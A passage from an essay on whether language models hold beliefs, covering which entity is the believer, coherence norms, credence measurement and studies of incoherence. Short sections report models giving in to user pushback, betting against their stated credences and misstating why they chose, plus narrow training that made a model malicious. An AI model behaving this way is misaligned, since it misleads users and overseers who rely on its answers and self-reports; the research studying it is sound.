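If the model is the believer, it contradicts itself when two users ask it the same question and give it the same information, and it tells one that the capital of Spain is Madrid and the other that it is Barcelona. Answers given as part of a story or game don't count as contradictions, just as a novelist doesn't contradict herself when two of her characters disagree.

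Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), rejects the model as a candidate for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). A model is an abstract function that could exist even if no computer ever ran it. It stays the same throughout a conversation, while the thing a user talks to seems to change. Its behaviour also varies too much between contexts for any single description to fit. This third reason is strong for goals and opinions but weaker for a fact like Spain's capital, because a good model gives the same answer nearly every time someone simply asks.

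A particular computer would be a worse candidate. A service may process a user's first message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine may be handling other people's conversations at the same time. Chalmers therefore thinks that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains this with his example of an Amazon shopping cart, which is spread over machines around the world but is still a real thing that a customer can use.

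If the instance is the believer, only what happens within one conversation counts. The instance contradicts itself if it tells the user that the capital of Spain is Madrid and that it is Barcelona in the same reply. Two conversations that end with different answers are like two people who disagree.

Chalmers prefers to speak of a "thread", a series of stages linked by roughly a relation of memory (definition quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). One stage succeeds another when a service passes the history of a conversation to whichever machine will continue it. If the service changes models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length, the same thread continues with a new instance. If the first model said Madrid and the second said Barcelona, Chalmers would see one believer that changed its answer. Beckmann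 and Butlin would see two, because the second model can't use the first one's internal states and has to build its own from the transcript.

If the character holds the beliefs, the helpful assistant contradicts itself when it gives opposite answers in two conversations, but not when the same model plays a villain who denies what the assistant said.

Chalmers often hears from people who say that a conscious entity has emerged from their long conversations with a model. He calls this entity Aura. Beckmann and Butlin describe a harder case, in which two users give Aura credible but incompatible reports of a recent event. If Aura is one believer, it now believes both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times, since in both cases the beliefs differ because the experiences do. But a person's later beliefs normally replace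 her earlier ones, whereas nothing ever brings Aura's two beliefs together. The defence also works only if the conversations supplied different information. If the assistant told one user that Spain's capital is Madrid and the other that it is Barcelona, and neither had told it anything about Spain, no difference in experience would explain the conflict.

### A separate agent for every session

In reply to the argument from instability, Goldstein and Levinstein attribute beliefs to each instance of a model. They concede that a model's behaviour varies from session to session, and explain this by saying that each session produces a different agent. If someone asks a model for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, the second agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Both tasks are difficult and the model does them well, so beliefs and desires may still best explain what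 each agent does. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein adds that looking for a single set of beliefs for a whole model is misguided.

The danger is that we can remove any contradiction by assigning the conflicting claims to different believers. If we counted each reply as coming from a new agent, a program that picked one-word replies at random would never contradict itself. Some people do divide the believer this finely. Congdon suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss, thinks that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion.

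Beckmann and Butlin give a reason to attribute beliefs to a single session rather than to several sessions together. As a model processes each token, it stores results that its attention heads can retrieve when it processes later ones. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 of these connections to earlier processing, 8 in each of its 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens. Some of what the connections carry resembles a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, which then ended in "rabbit". Separate sessions have no such connections between them, which is a principled reason to treat them as different agents.

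Treating each session as a separate agent removes fewer failures than it might seem to. Take the travel agent whose choice of city depended on whether a customer said "the capital" or "the capital city". If a model did this in two sessions, we could say two agents made the bookings and neither contradicted itself. But if either would have switched cities when its customer used the other phrase, its belief was unstable, even if nobody ever found out. Researchers can test this by copying a session and continuing the copies with different wordings.

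The reply doesn't help when a model gives in to pushback within one conversation, because the same instance says Madrid and later says Barcelona. We can say that the instance changed its mind, which isn't a contradiction, but it did so without evidence, and the reply was supposed to explain that instability.

### Changes of character within a conversation

A defender could also divide the session, so that when the character changes, the believer changes too. Beckmann and Butlin call this the instance-persona view and consider it a serious option, because characters seem to correspond to something inside the model.

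Much of their evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions as each of 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. In one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between characters. The most important dimension in all three models ran from characters that resemble the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to others such as ghost and demon. During a conversation designed to bring out Aura, a model's activations drifted steadily away from the assistant end of this dimension. When the researchers prevented the drift, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

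Beckmann and Butlin then tested how a character lasts from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and edited the activations, or intermediate results, that it had stored while processing its own earlier replies. They left the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. The character therefore depended partly on the stored activations and not only on the transcript.

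On the instance-persona view, a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two believers, who can disagree without contradiction. But Aura begins with access to everything the assistant stored, which is a difficulty for the view. Beckmann and Butlin compare the case to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and most philosophers would say he was the same person before and after the accident.

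Even if the view is right about Aura, it probably doesn't help with the Madrid case. A model that gives in to a user usually keeps acting as a polite assistant. Researchers have found a direction in some models' activations that corresponds to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, and giving in might involve a shift along it. But Beckmann and Butlin treat small shifts within a character's normal range as something like changes of mood, and someone who agrees to a falsehood because she is in an obliging mood is still the same person who knew better a minute earlier.

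### Role play

Another response is that a language model is only a system playing parts, so there is no believer to divide. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds explain this with the game of Twenty Questions. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start, and each answer rules out some of the objects it could still name. They suggest that it likewise keeps a range of possible characters open and never settles on exactly one, though they don't mean that the model explicitly represents each of them. The changing targets in Luo and colleagues' later experiments support part of this account.

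On this view, "The capital is Barcelona" may just be a line that suits the role, and contradicting an earlier line needn't mean that beliefs conflict. Congdon uses a similar point against Chalmers. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once, so they look more like predictions that depend heavily on context than like a psychological state.

But a model can change what it says without changing much internally. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that when models convincingly played historical figures, the models' internal representations of truth remained largely intact. Other researchers found that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. We would expect this from an actor with views of its own, and it suggests that there can be a believer behind a shallow role.

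Training can also change a model's character. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it became malicious on unrelated subjects too. Sturgeon and colleagues found that this kind of training changes a model's representations of truth more broadly than role play does. Lampinen and colleagues found that even a direction separating true claims from false ones in a model's representations can depend on the character. A probe that classifies "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true while a model is the assistant might therefore classify it as false after such a change. Researchers probing a model for beliefs would have to specify which character they were testing.

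### Several lines of reasoning from one case

Smolin and Wilder mainly tested how well a single degree of belief predicts a model's answers, but they also compared instances of the same model. They used 30 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. The model reasoned about each case five separate times without being told to give a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times from each line of reasoning, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each area. The five lines of reasoning for each case started with the same weights and facts, and differed only because sampling is random.

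About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning the instance had followed. The measure is

share = variance between lines ÷ (variance between lines + variance within lines),

where variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lines' average answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and so do repeated answers from the same line. The share is then 100 ÷ (100 + 100), or one half. It would also be one half if both standard deviations were 1 point and all the instances nearly agreed. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's beliefs are peculiar to an instance. It means that the differences between answers aren't all noise, because an instance that has reasoned its way to a high or low estimate tends to give a similar estimate when asked again.

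Smolin and Wilder tested how much instances share by sampling 20 lines of reasoning for each case and asking for three probability judgements and 13 decisions after each line. They then used the judgements to predict the decisions, and vice versa. Evidence from an instance that had followed a different line usually had some predictive value, but evidence from the same line generally worked better, and sometimes much better.

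Instances of a model seem, then, to start with similar beliefs because they share its weights, and their beliefs seem to diverge as they reason. If two instances put a patient's risk at 20 and 40 per cent, this can count as a disagreement under the separate-agents reply. But both had the same evidence about the patient, so chance played a large part in what each came to believe. That may be tolerable in hard cases like this, since a doctor who considered the same patient twice might also reach different estimates. We would expect much less divergence about the capital of Spain. The experiment used only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, which were not the strongest models in the study, so the balance between shared and individual beliefs may be different in better models.

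### Sessions that share a memory

ChatGPT can save information about a user and draw on it in later conversations, so Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that current agents begin each session from a "blank slate" isn't true of every current product. The blogger lnebres, in *suspiciously latent syllogisms*, expects a model to remember a private phrase reliably only if the phrase is in a "Memories" section like ChatGPT's. An agent that can edit files can also leave notes for its next session. These memories are text that the surrounding program adds to the new context.

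Such a memory lets information accumulate. If a user says in March that she is moving to Madrid, the assistant can take this into account when she asks about schools in June. If June's instance has a note of the move and recommends schools in Barcelona anyway, we can't excuse the conflict between sessions by saying that this instance is a separate agent that lacked the information.

It is less clear whether shared notes make two sessions one believer. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person's identity over time depends on psychological links such as memory, not on the body. But each stage of a thread receives the whole conversation, while a saved note may preserve one sentence from an hour of talk. Such notes are like a diary that someone with amnesia reads every morning. The diary connects her days, but she has still lost most of what she thought and felt.

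A lasting memory would also make beliefs easier to revise, for better or worse. If a user showed the model good evidence that Spain had moved its capital, the program could save the news, and later instances wouldn't have to learn it again. That would partly meet Helton's demand that beliefs respond to evidence. But if the user merely kept insisting until the model gave in, and the program saved "The capital of Spain is Barcelona", the next instance would start with that mistake in its context, and its belief about Madrid would have to withstand the false note as well as an insistent user.

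These notes usually belong to a user's account, so the believer could also be a model together with everything saved for one person. A company might later replace the model and keep the notes. One could extend Chalmers's idea of a thread to say that the same believer continues, but Beckmann and Butlin's argument about changes of model suggests that a new believer would be reading its predecessor's notes.

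## How much coherence belief requires

Saved memory can also make a single believer inconsistent. It may have one note that the user lives in Madrid and another that the user lives in Barcelona. Two conflicting entries in a person's diary wouldn't suggest that she had no beliefs, but if every entry conflicted with every other, a reader could learn nothing from it about what she believed. Philosophers disagree about how much coherence a believer needs.

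Some coherence requirement seems unavoidable. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that any behaviour fits some set of beliefs and desires if they are strange enough. Anyone who infers beliefs from behaviour therefore has to assume something about how a believer's beliefs, words and actions ought to fit together. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, finds such an assumption in interpretationism, dispositionalism and Fodor's version of representationalism.

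### Contradictory beliefs in one person

The philosopher David Lewis used his own mistake as an example. He once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. At least one of these beliefs had to be false, and he could have worked that out at any time.

Davidson thought that interpreting someone means finding them largely consistent. If a speaker seemed to say that the street both was and was not parallel to the railway, Davidson would suspect that the listener had misunderstood. But he allowed that a person can hold two conflicting beliefs if something in the mind keeps them apart and most of the person's other beliefs make sense. Lewis easily meets both conditions.

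On Dennett's view, the intentional stance stops giving clear results where someone stops being rational, so there may be no fact about exactly what Lewis believed about the angle between the street and the railway. An observer could still predict what he would say and which way he would turn, but would have to explain the lapse by how his memory worked. His other beliefs about Princeton would be unaffected.

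In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak objected that no finite creature could be perfectly consistent. A truth table for checking whether 138 independent claims are consistent has 2¹³⁸ rows. Even a computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe to finish. Cherniak therefore required only that a believer make some of the useful inferences open to it and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise. Lewis meets this standard if a glance at a map would have led him to correct himself.

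Lewis himself explained the inconsistency by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments. Different fragments guided him on different occasions, and none contained all three claims. Stalnaker had a further reason to divide beliefs. He represented what someone believes as the set of possible situations in which all their beliefs are true. No possible situation makes contradictory beliefs true, so if Lewis had a single set, it would be empty. Every claim is trivially true throughout an empty set, so Lewis would count as believing everything. Stalnaker avoided this by allowing one person to have several belief states, each consistent. Someone can then believe p in one state and q in another without believing "p and q" in either.

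The idea that beliefs can be held in separate compartments seems to fit language models. Goldstein describes the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can't answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" The model can use the information for one purpose but not for another. The problem was much rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

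But appealing to compartments can excuse any inconsistency, as can counting every reply as a new believer. Compartments help to explain behaviour only if each one guides a range of actions and an observer can predict when it will do so. Saying that the imaginary travel agent had two compartments, because its bookings depended on the customer's wording, would only redescribe the failure.

### Why credences should add up

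Credences can conflict even when no two full beliefs do. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain in Madrid tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth €1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost €1.20 and exactly one will pay out, so the model loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from the model for 80 cents and collect €1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The model avoids one here only if its two credences add up to 1.

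Betting losses might not matter to someone who never bets. Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on an argument about accuracy by the philosopher James Joyce. A truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0, and the Brier score adds up the squared distances between each credence and the right value, so a lower score is better. Someone with credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that come closer to the truth however things turn out.

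These arguments show that a believer ought to be coherent, but not that an incoherent system has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. An incoherent model could be either irrational or arational.

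On one view, how much coherence belief requires of a model depends on how developers trained it. Text contains many contradictions, unlike the world people learn from, and a model trained only to predict text need not be more coherent than the text is. If post-training makes the model aim at truth, the norm of coherence applies to it, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

Most models in use have had both kinds of training, so a contradiction might be a lapse in rationality or a faithful copy of contradictory text. In a related project, Hase, Hofweber and others trained a new model on partly artificial text and controlled how much it contradicted itself. The model's probabilities appeared to track the amount of contradiction, which suggests that at least some incoherence comes from the training text.

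### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

Goldstein argues that a next-word predictor can never be ideally rational, because picking the likeliest answer to a question about probability is a different task from estimating a probability. Suppose Ana and Ben are two of several candidates in an election. In separate conversations, someone asks a model how likely it is that Ana will win, that Ben will win, and that one or the other will win. The model divides its probability among three views of the race:

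| View | Model's probability for the view | Ana wins | Ben wins | Ana or Ben wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will follow view A and give Ana a 30 per cent chance of winning and Ben 40 per cent. But on both views B and C, which together have a probability of 0.6, the chance that one or the other wins is 30 per cent. So the model will give 30 per cent for that too, when it should give 70, the sum of its first two answers.

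A bookmaker can exploit this with tickets that pay $100 if they win. The model buys a ticket on Ana for $30 and one on Ben for $40, and sells a ticket on "Ana or Ben" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If either candidate wins, it collects $100 and owes $100, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so it loses $40 in every case.

A person similarly torn between the three views would average them. Her credence in Ana would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21 per cent. The same method would give 25 per cent for Ben and 46 per cent for either, which is the sum of the two. Random sampling would make the model even less coherent, since it could then give different answers to the same question.

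The same problem can make preferences circular. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking train, bus, plane, and 0.2 to each of three others: bus, plane, train; plane, train, bus; and plane, bus, train. Given two options at a time, it will pick the train over the bus, the bus over the plane and the plane over the train, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could keep offering it swaps around this circle and charge a small fee for each one, indefinitely.

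The argument assumes that the model's token probabilities reflect a consistent set of views, as in the table, and that they are spread over several answers, with no single view getting more than half. Goldstein thinks training pushes models towards both conditions. Text about likelihoods is as varied as any other text, so a model predicts it best by spreading its probability.

The second assumption is doubtful. A model could average the three views before it answers and then give nearly all its probability to "21 per cent". Goldstein replies that training discourages such extreme predictions. Yet good models do give nearly all their probability to one token when the preceding text determines it, as at the end of a worked sum. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and that reasoning can determine the number. Post-training can also reward correct answers instead of typical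 ones. Goldstein has shown how a next-word predictor can be incoherent even when its token probabilities are coherent, but not that every next-word predictor must be incoherent.

He also allows that a model can be coherent within one conversation. If the transcript already contains 30 per cent for Ana and 40 per cent for Ben, a model that is certain of the rules of probability will answer 70 per cent for Ana or Ben. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports this contrast. Models asked for probabilities in separate conversations often broke three rules: that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, that a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, and that a claim has the same probability however one describes it. Within one conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. This fits the view that the believer is the instance, but the model may only be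 matching its earlier answers. Goldstein compares such a model to a person with circular preferences who avoids losing money by sticking to her earlier choices, and leaves open whether she has coherent desires or only a policy that hides incoherent ones.

### Whether falling short counts against belief

Few philosophers require believers to be perfectly coherent. Goldstein attributes that demand only to the most radical interpretationists, who hold that having credences is nothing more than having preferences that fit the axioms of decision theory. Human preferences may also be circular, which would violate these axioms. A more tempting view, which he associates with Lewis, is that someone's credences and desires are the most natural ones that approximately match their choices. On this view, someone can have beliefs despite local failures of coherence.

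Goldstein's deeper worry is about why models fail. We can describe a person as mostly pursuing her goals in light of her beliefs, apart from some random error and a few known biases. He thinks there is a better explanation of a language model's behavior, which is that it simply follows its token probabilities, so we would not need beliefs to explain what it does.

But as Lederman and Mahowald's example of the professor of French history showed, no one can use an explanation of this kind to predict a model's answer to a new question without running the model. A complete account of a person's neurons would also fully explain what she says, and it wouldn't show that she has no beliefs. The important test is whether attributing beliefs to a model, while allowing for some error, predicts its behaviour well, and researchers can run that test.

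A model might also have coherent credences that its answers don't express. Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its token probabilities. She would still have beliefs, even though the model's bets lost money. He accepts that something like this is possible but doubts that the internal states researchers have found are beliefs. In people, beliefs combine with desires to produce action, whereas these states seem to affect the output without any desire. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use makes this at least partly testable. If editing one internal state changes a model's advice in different ways depending on the goal the model has been given, that state is combining with something like a desire.

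### How to read a credence from a model

Before testing whether a model's credences are coherent, researchers need a way to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues propose using the probabilities the model computes for its next words. They ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and do the same for all the ways of saying no. The credence is then

cr(p) = yes ÷ (yes + no).

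Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.54 to "yes", 0.06 to other forms of assent such as "sure", 0.15 to all forms of denial, and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence in p is the probability of assent divided by the probability of assent or denial, which is 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 0.8. Without the division, the probability of avoiding the question would be counted as doubt about p.

The method works for any proposition that one can phrase as a question, and it allows a model's credences to be incoherent. A model might have a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.4 in its denial, and Hofweber and colleagues would count this as a fault in the model rather than in the method. They acknowledge that the method fails for a model that lies, because its answers then don't express its beliefs.

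Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) rejects a formula of the same form. If "yes" and "no" matter because they express attitudes to a claim, then so do "probably" and "unlikely", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude some hedged answers because they partly describe the speaker's own state of mind, but the probabilities can still change with the wording of the question. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different numbers, and neither question is a better measure of the model's credence.

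Keeling and Street also doubt the two other common methods. Asking a model how confident it is yields a random draw from the answers it might have given. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers reduces this noise, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. One of these is temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours the more likely tokens and can be changed without altering the model's weights. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and at a temperature of 1 "yes" has a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 4², or 16 to 1, and "yes" comes up 94 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 2 they become √4, or 2 to 1, and "yes" comes up 67 per cent of the time.

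Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may be the natural choice. But they see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer reveals a credence. It doesn't in people, since someone who is 70 per cent sure that Fincher directed the film may say yes every time.

They conclude that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and existing methods might fail to measure them. Their objections are strongest against treating any one answer as the credence itself. A thermometer whose readings vary a little can still be useful if they rise and fall with other signs of heat. Similarly, if a model's stated probabilities rise and fall with its choices across many cases, that is evidence that they measure something real. Smolin and Wilder provide evidence of this kind, finding that one stated probability captures most of what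 the best models' other answers reveal.

### Evidence of incoherence

Early studies found plenty of incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, showed that models' judgements often violated equations that any coherent probabilities must satisfy. The errors were systematic and resembled human ones. When the models judged the same event repeatedly, their answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. If such errors ruled out belief, they would rule it out for people too.

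Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, looked at how models change their credences when they receive evidence. The standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after learning evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

Suppose a model gives a hypothesis H a credence of 0.3, and assigns evidence E a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. The probability of E is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, so after learning E the model should have a credence of 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63, in H. If its stated credence is 0.93, it is off by 30 percentage points. Pal and colleagues report average differences of up to 30 per cent between the credences that models stated and the correct updates of their earlier ones. Often the models' credences were better before they received the extra information.

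Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms of updating apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive. But when a model reads a new fact and revises a forecast, the fact seems to serve as evidence in the ordinary sense. Models' poor updating then looks like a real failing, though they can fail in this way only if they have something to update.

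In another test, Pal and colleagues asked models for their confidence on open questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and then had the models place bets. A model that puts an event at 70 per cent when the market price implies 55 should bet on the event. In many cases the models bet the other way. Trust in the market can't easily explain this, because a model that learned from the price might lower its estimate from 70 towards 55 but would have no reason to go below 55 and bet against the event. These problems also appeared in strong models whose answers were accurate or whose stated confidence matched how often they were right.

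Betting against one's own credence is a more serious problem for belief than a small error in arithmetic. On Stalnaker's account, beliefs are partly dispositions to act, so if a model regularly bets against the probability it states, that probability would not be its credence. Its bets might still reveal a different one. Later papers continue to find incoherence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) reports inconsistencies in models' probabilistic beliefs, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models of various families and release years updated inaccurately when they answered without reasoning first.

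*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's belief stays consistent as its context grows. It uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that problem-solving ability won't affect the result. Size alone did not improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. However, the models with this extra training also made more logical errors, so consistent belief and good logic may be partly separate abilities.

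*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a different trend. In five families of models trained only to predict text, the larger and more capable models updated their credences more in line with Bayes' rule. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since this one measured how credences respond to evidence and the other measured whether a choice stays consistent as the text continues. Together they suggest that different kinds of coherence can change differently as models get larger.

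Plain contradictions seem to be less common. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested for them by asking models the same questions repeatedly, excluding questions where ambiguity or indifference could excuse opposite answers. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had trained on a narrow task to study a particular flaw often did, including on questions about themselves and AI safety. A leading model can therefore be far more coherent in what it affirms than in the numbers it attaches to its beliefs.

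### When the stated reason is not the real one

A model can also misdescribe why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. The model chose one option and said which attribute had mattered most.

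Freedman and Toni used a model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, efficacy adds 1.5 for A and safety adds 2 for B. With the other attributes equal, they would predict that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

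The study covered four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. The predictions matched the models' choices 80.4 per cent of the time, but the attribute a model named matched the one inferred from its behaviour only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes were almost equally important. The stated and inferred attributes differed in 42 per cent of the quarter of cases where the two leading attributes were closest in importance, compared with 11 per cent of the quarter where they were furthest apart.

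To test which reason better explained the model's choice, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred attributes differed and removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, and removing the stated one did so in 36 per cent. But the models weren't naming attributes at random. When one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, they named it at most 0.3 per cent of the time.

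Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most a weak kind of belief, limited to the decision at hand. But the mismatch is mainly evidence that models lack knowledge of their own reasons. Someone who says she bought a car for its safety, when she actually chose it for its colour, may still have coherent beliefs about the car.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that people also break the rules of probability, react to wording and act against what they say. They ask whether a model's answers are still orderly enough for a single degree of belief to predict them.

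The study tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of GPT-5.6 called Luna and Terra. It used 500 cases in each of the three areas also covered by its comparison of instances: kidney disease, the game Werewolf, and social science experiments. In the social science cases, the model had to judge which of two versions of a survey would produce the higher average result.

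Each case came with 16 questions for the model. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions with explicit stakes, in four matched sets of three.

One matched set works as follows. The model should screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. It should accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. And it should screen if missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person. Suppose its credence is 0.25:

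- The threshold is 0.20, and 0.25 is above it, so the model should screen.
- The bet is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average, so it should accept.
- Screening has an expected cost of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and not screening has one of 0.25 × 4 = 1, so it should screen.

At a credence of 0.15, the bet has an expected value of 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25 points. Screening has an expected loss of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for not screening, so all three answers should be no. A model that chooses only by the average result should switch from no to yes at a credence of exactly 0.20 in all three cases.

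Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The model's stated probabilities should scatter around z, and its chance of saying yes to a decision should rise with z according to

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). They estimate α and β separately for each decision, and β has to be positive. Together α and β determine the switching point, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The size of β determines how sharp the switch is. With a switching point of 0.20 and a z of 0.25, the chance of a yes is about 64 per cent if β is 2, and about 95 per cent if β is 10.

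Without these restrictions, a flexible enough formula could turn a single number into any behaviour. They require that a higher degree of belief make the model more inclined to act as if the event is real. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers per case and another with more flexible curves, but neither predicted noticeably better.

They estimated the formulas on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They measured success mainly by concordance. If a model recommended screening for one patient and not for another, the predictions should rank the first patient higher. Concordance is the share of such pairs ranked correctly, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking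 scores 1.

The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Smaller and older models did much worse. Their answers still tended to rise with the hidden number, but weakly and noisily, whereas the strong models' answers came closer to switching at a definite point.

The predictions also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder could fit the formula to thresholds and error costs and use it to predict bets, or fit it to two subject areas and apply it to the third. For the most capable models, these predictions stayed accurate, accounting for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than predictions about familiar kinds of question. This partly answers Goldstein's worry, since belief plus some error does predict what these models will do, even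 in situations not used to fit the formula.

These results may be compatible with Pal and colleagues' finding that models bet against their own stated beliefs. The studies used different models and tasks, and Smolin and Wilder didn't test how models update or show them a market price. The studies also count different things as coherence. A model can score well on concordance if its ranking is consistent, even if its numbers are wrong. For example, a model that accepted a bet only when its credence was at least 0.4, although 0.2 would justify it, would turn down many good bets and still be easy to predict. The weaker models' reluctance to bet is a distortion of this kind. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities.

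*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* draws a similar distinction. A decision-maker can "truthfully" hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities, provided those beliefs contain the information behind its decisions. If that is right, belief requires a system's answers and actions to depend on one another in a regular way, a much weaker condition than obeying the laws of probability. Cherniak and Lewis set a standard close to this for people.

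The study covers only single decisions about unknowns with two possible answers. Most beliefs that matter in a long task are more complicated, and an agent has to keep them consistent as it acts on them. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which a program couldn't read all 16 of a model's answers. This hardly affected the strongest models but removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1, so Llama's results describe only the cases in which it followed the instructions.

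Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A hospital's risk calculator could estimate each patient's chance of kidney disease and apply the right rule to every threshold, bet and penalty for error. It would score almost perfectly on the medical cases, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patients. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator does only one thing, and that a simple description of its formula predicts its output better than attributing beliefs to it does, whereas the language model that judges the medical cases also judges cases about werewolves and survey experiments. A representationalist would want to know whether a single state inside the model serves as the hidden number, which nobody can tell from the answers alone.

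## Partial belief, quasi-belief and useful fiction

A hospital's risk calculator plainly has no beliefs. Whether language models have them is a harder question, and several philosophers decline to answer yes or no. Their positions are easy to confuse because under all of them a user can still say that a model "thinks" Madrid is the capital of Spain.

### In-between belief

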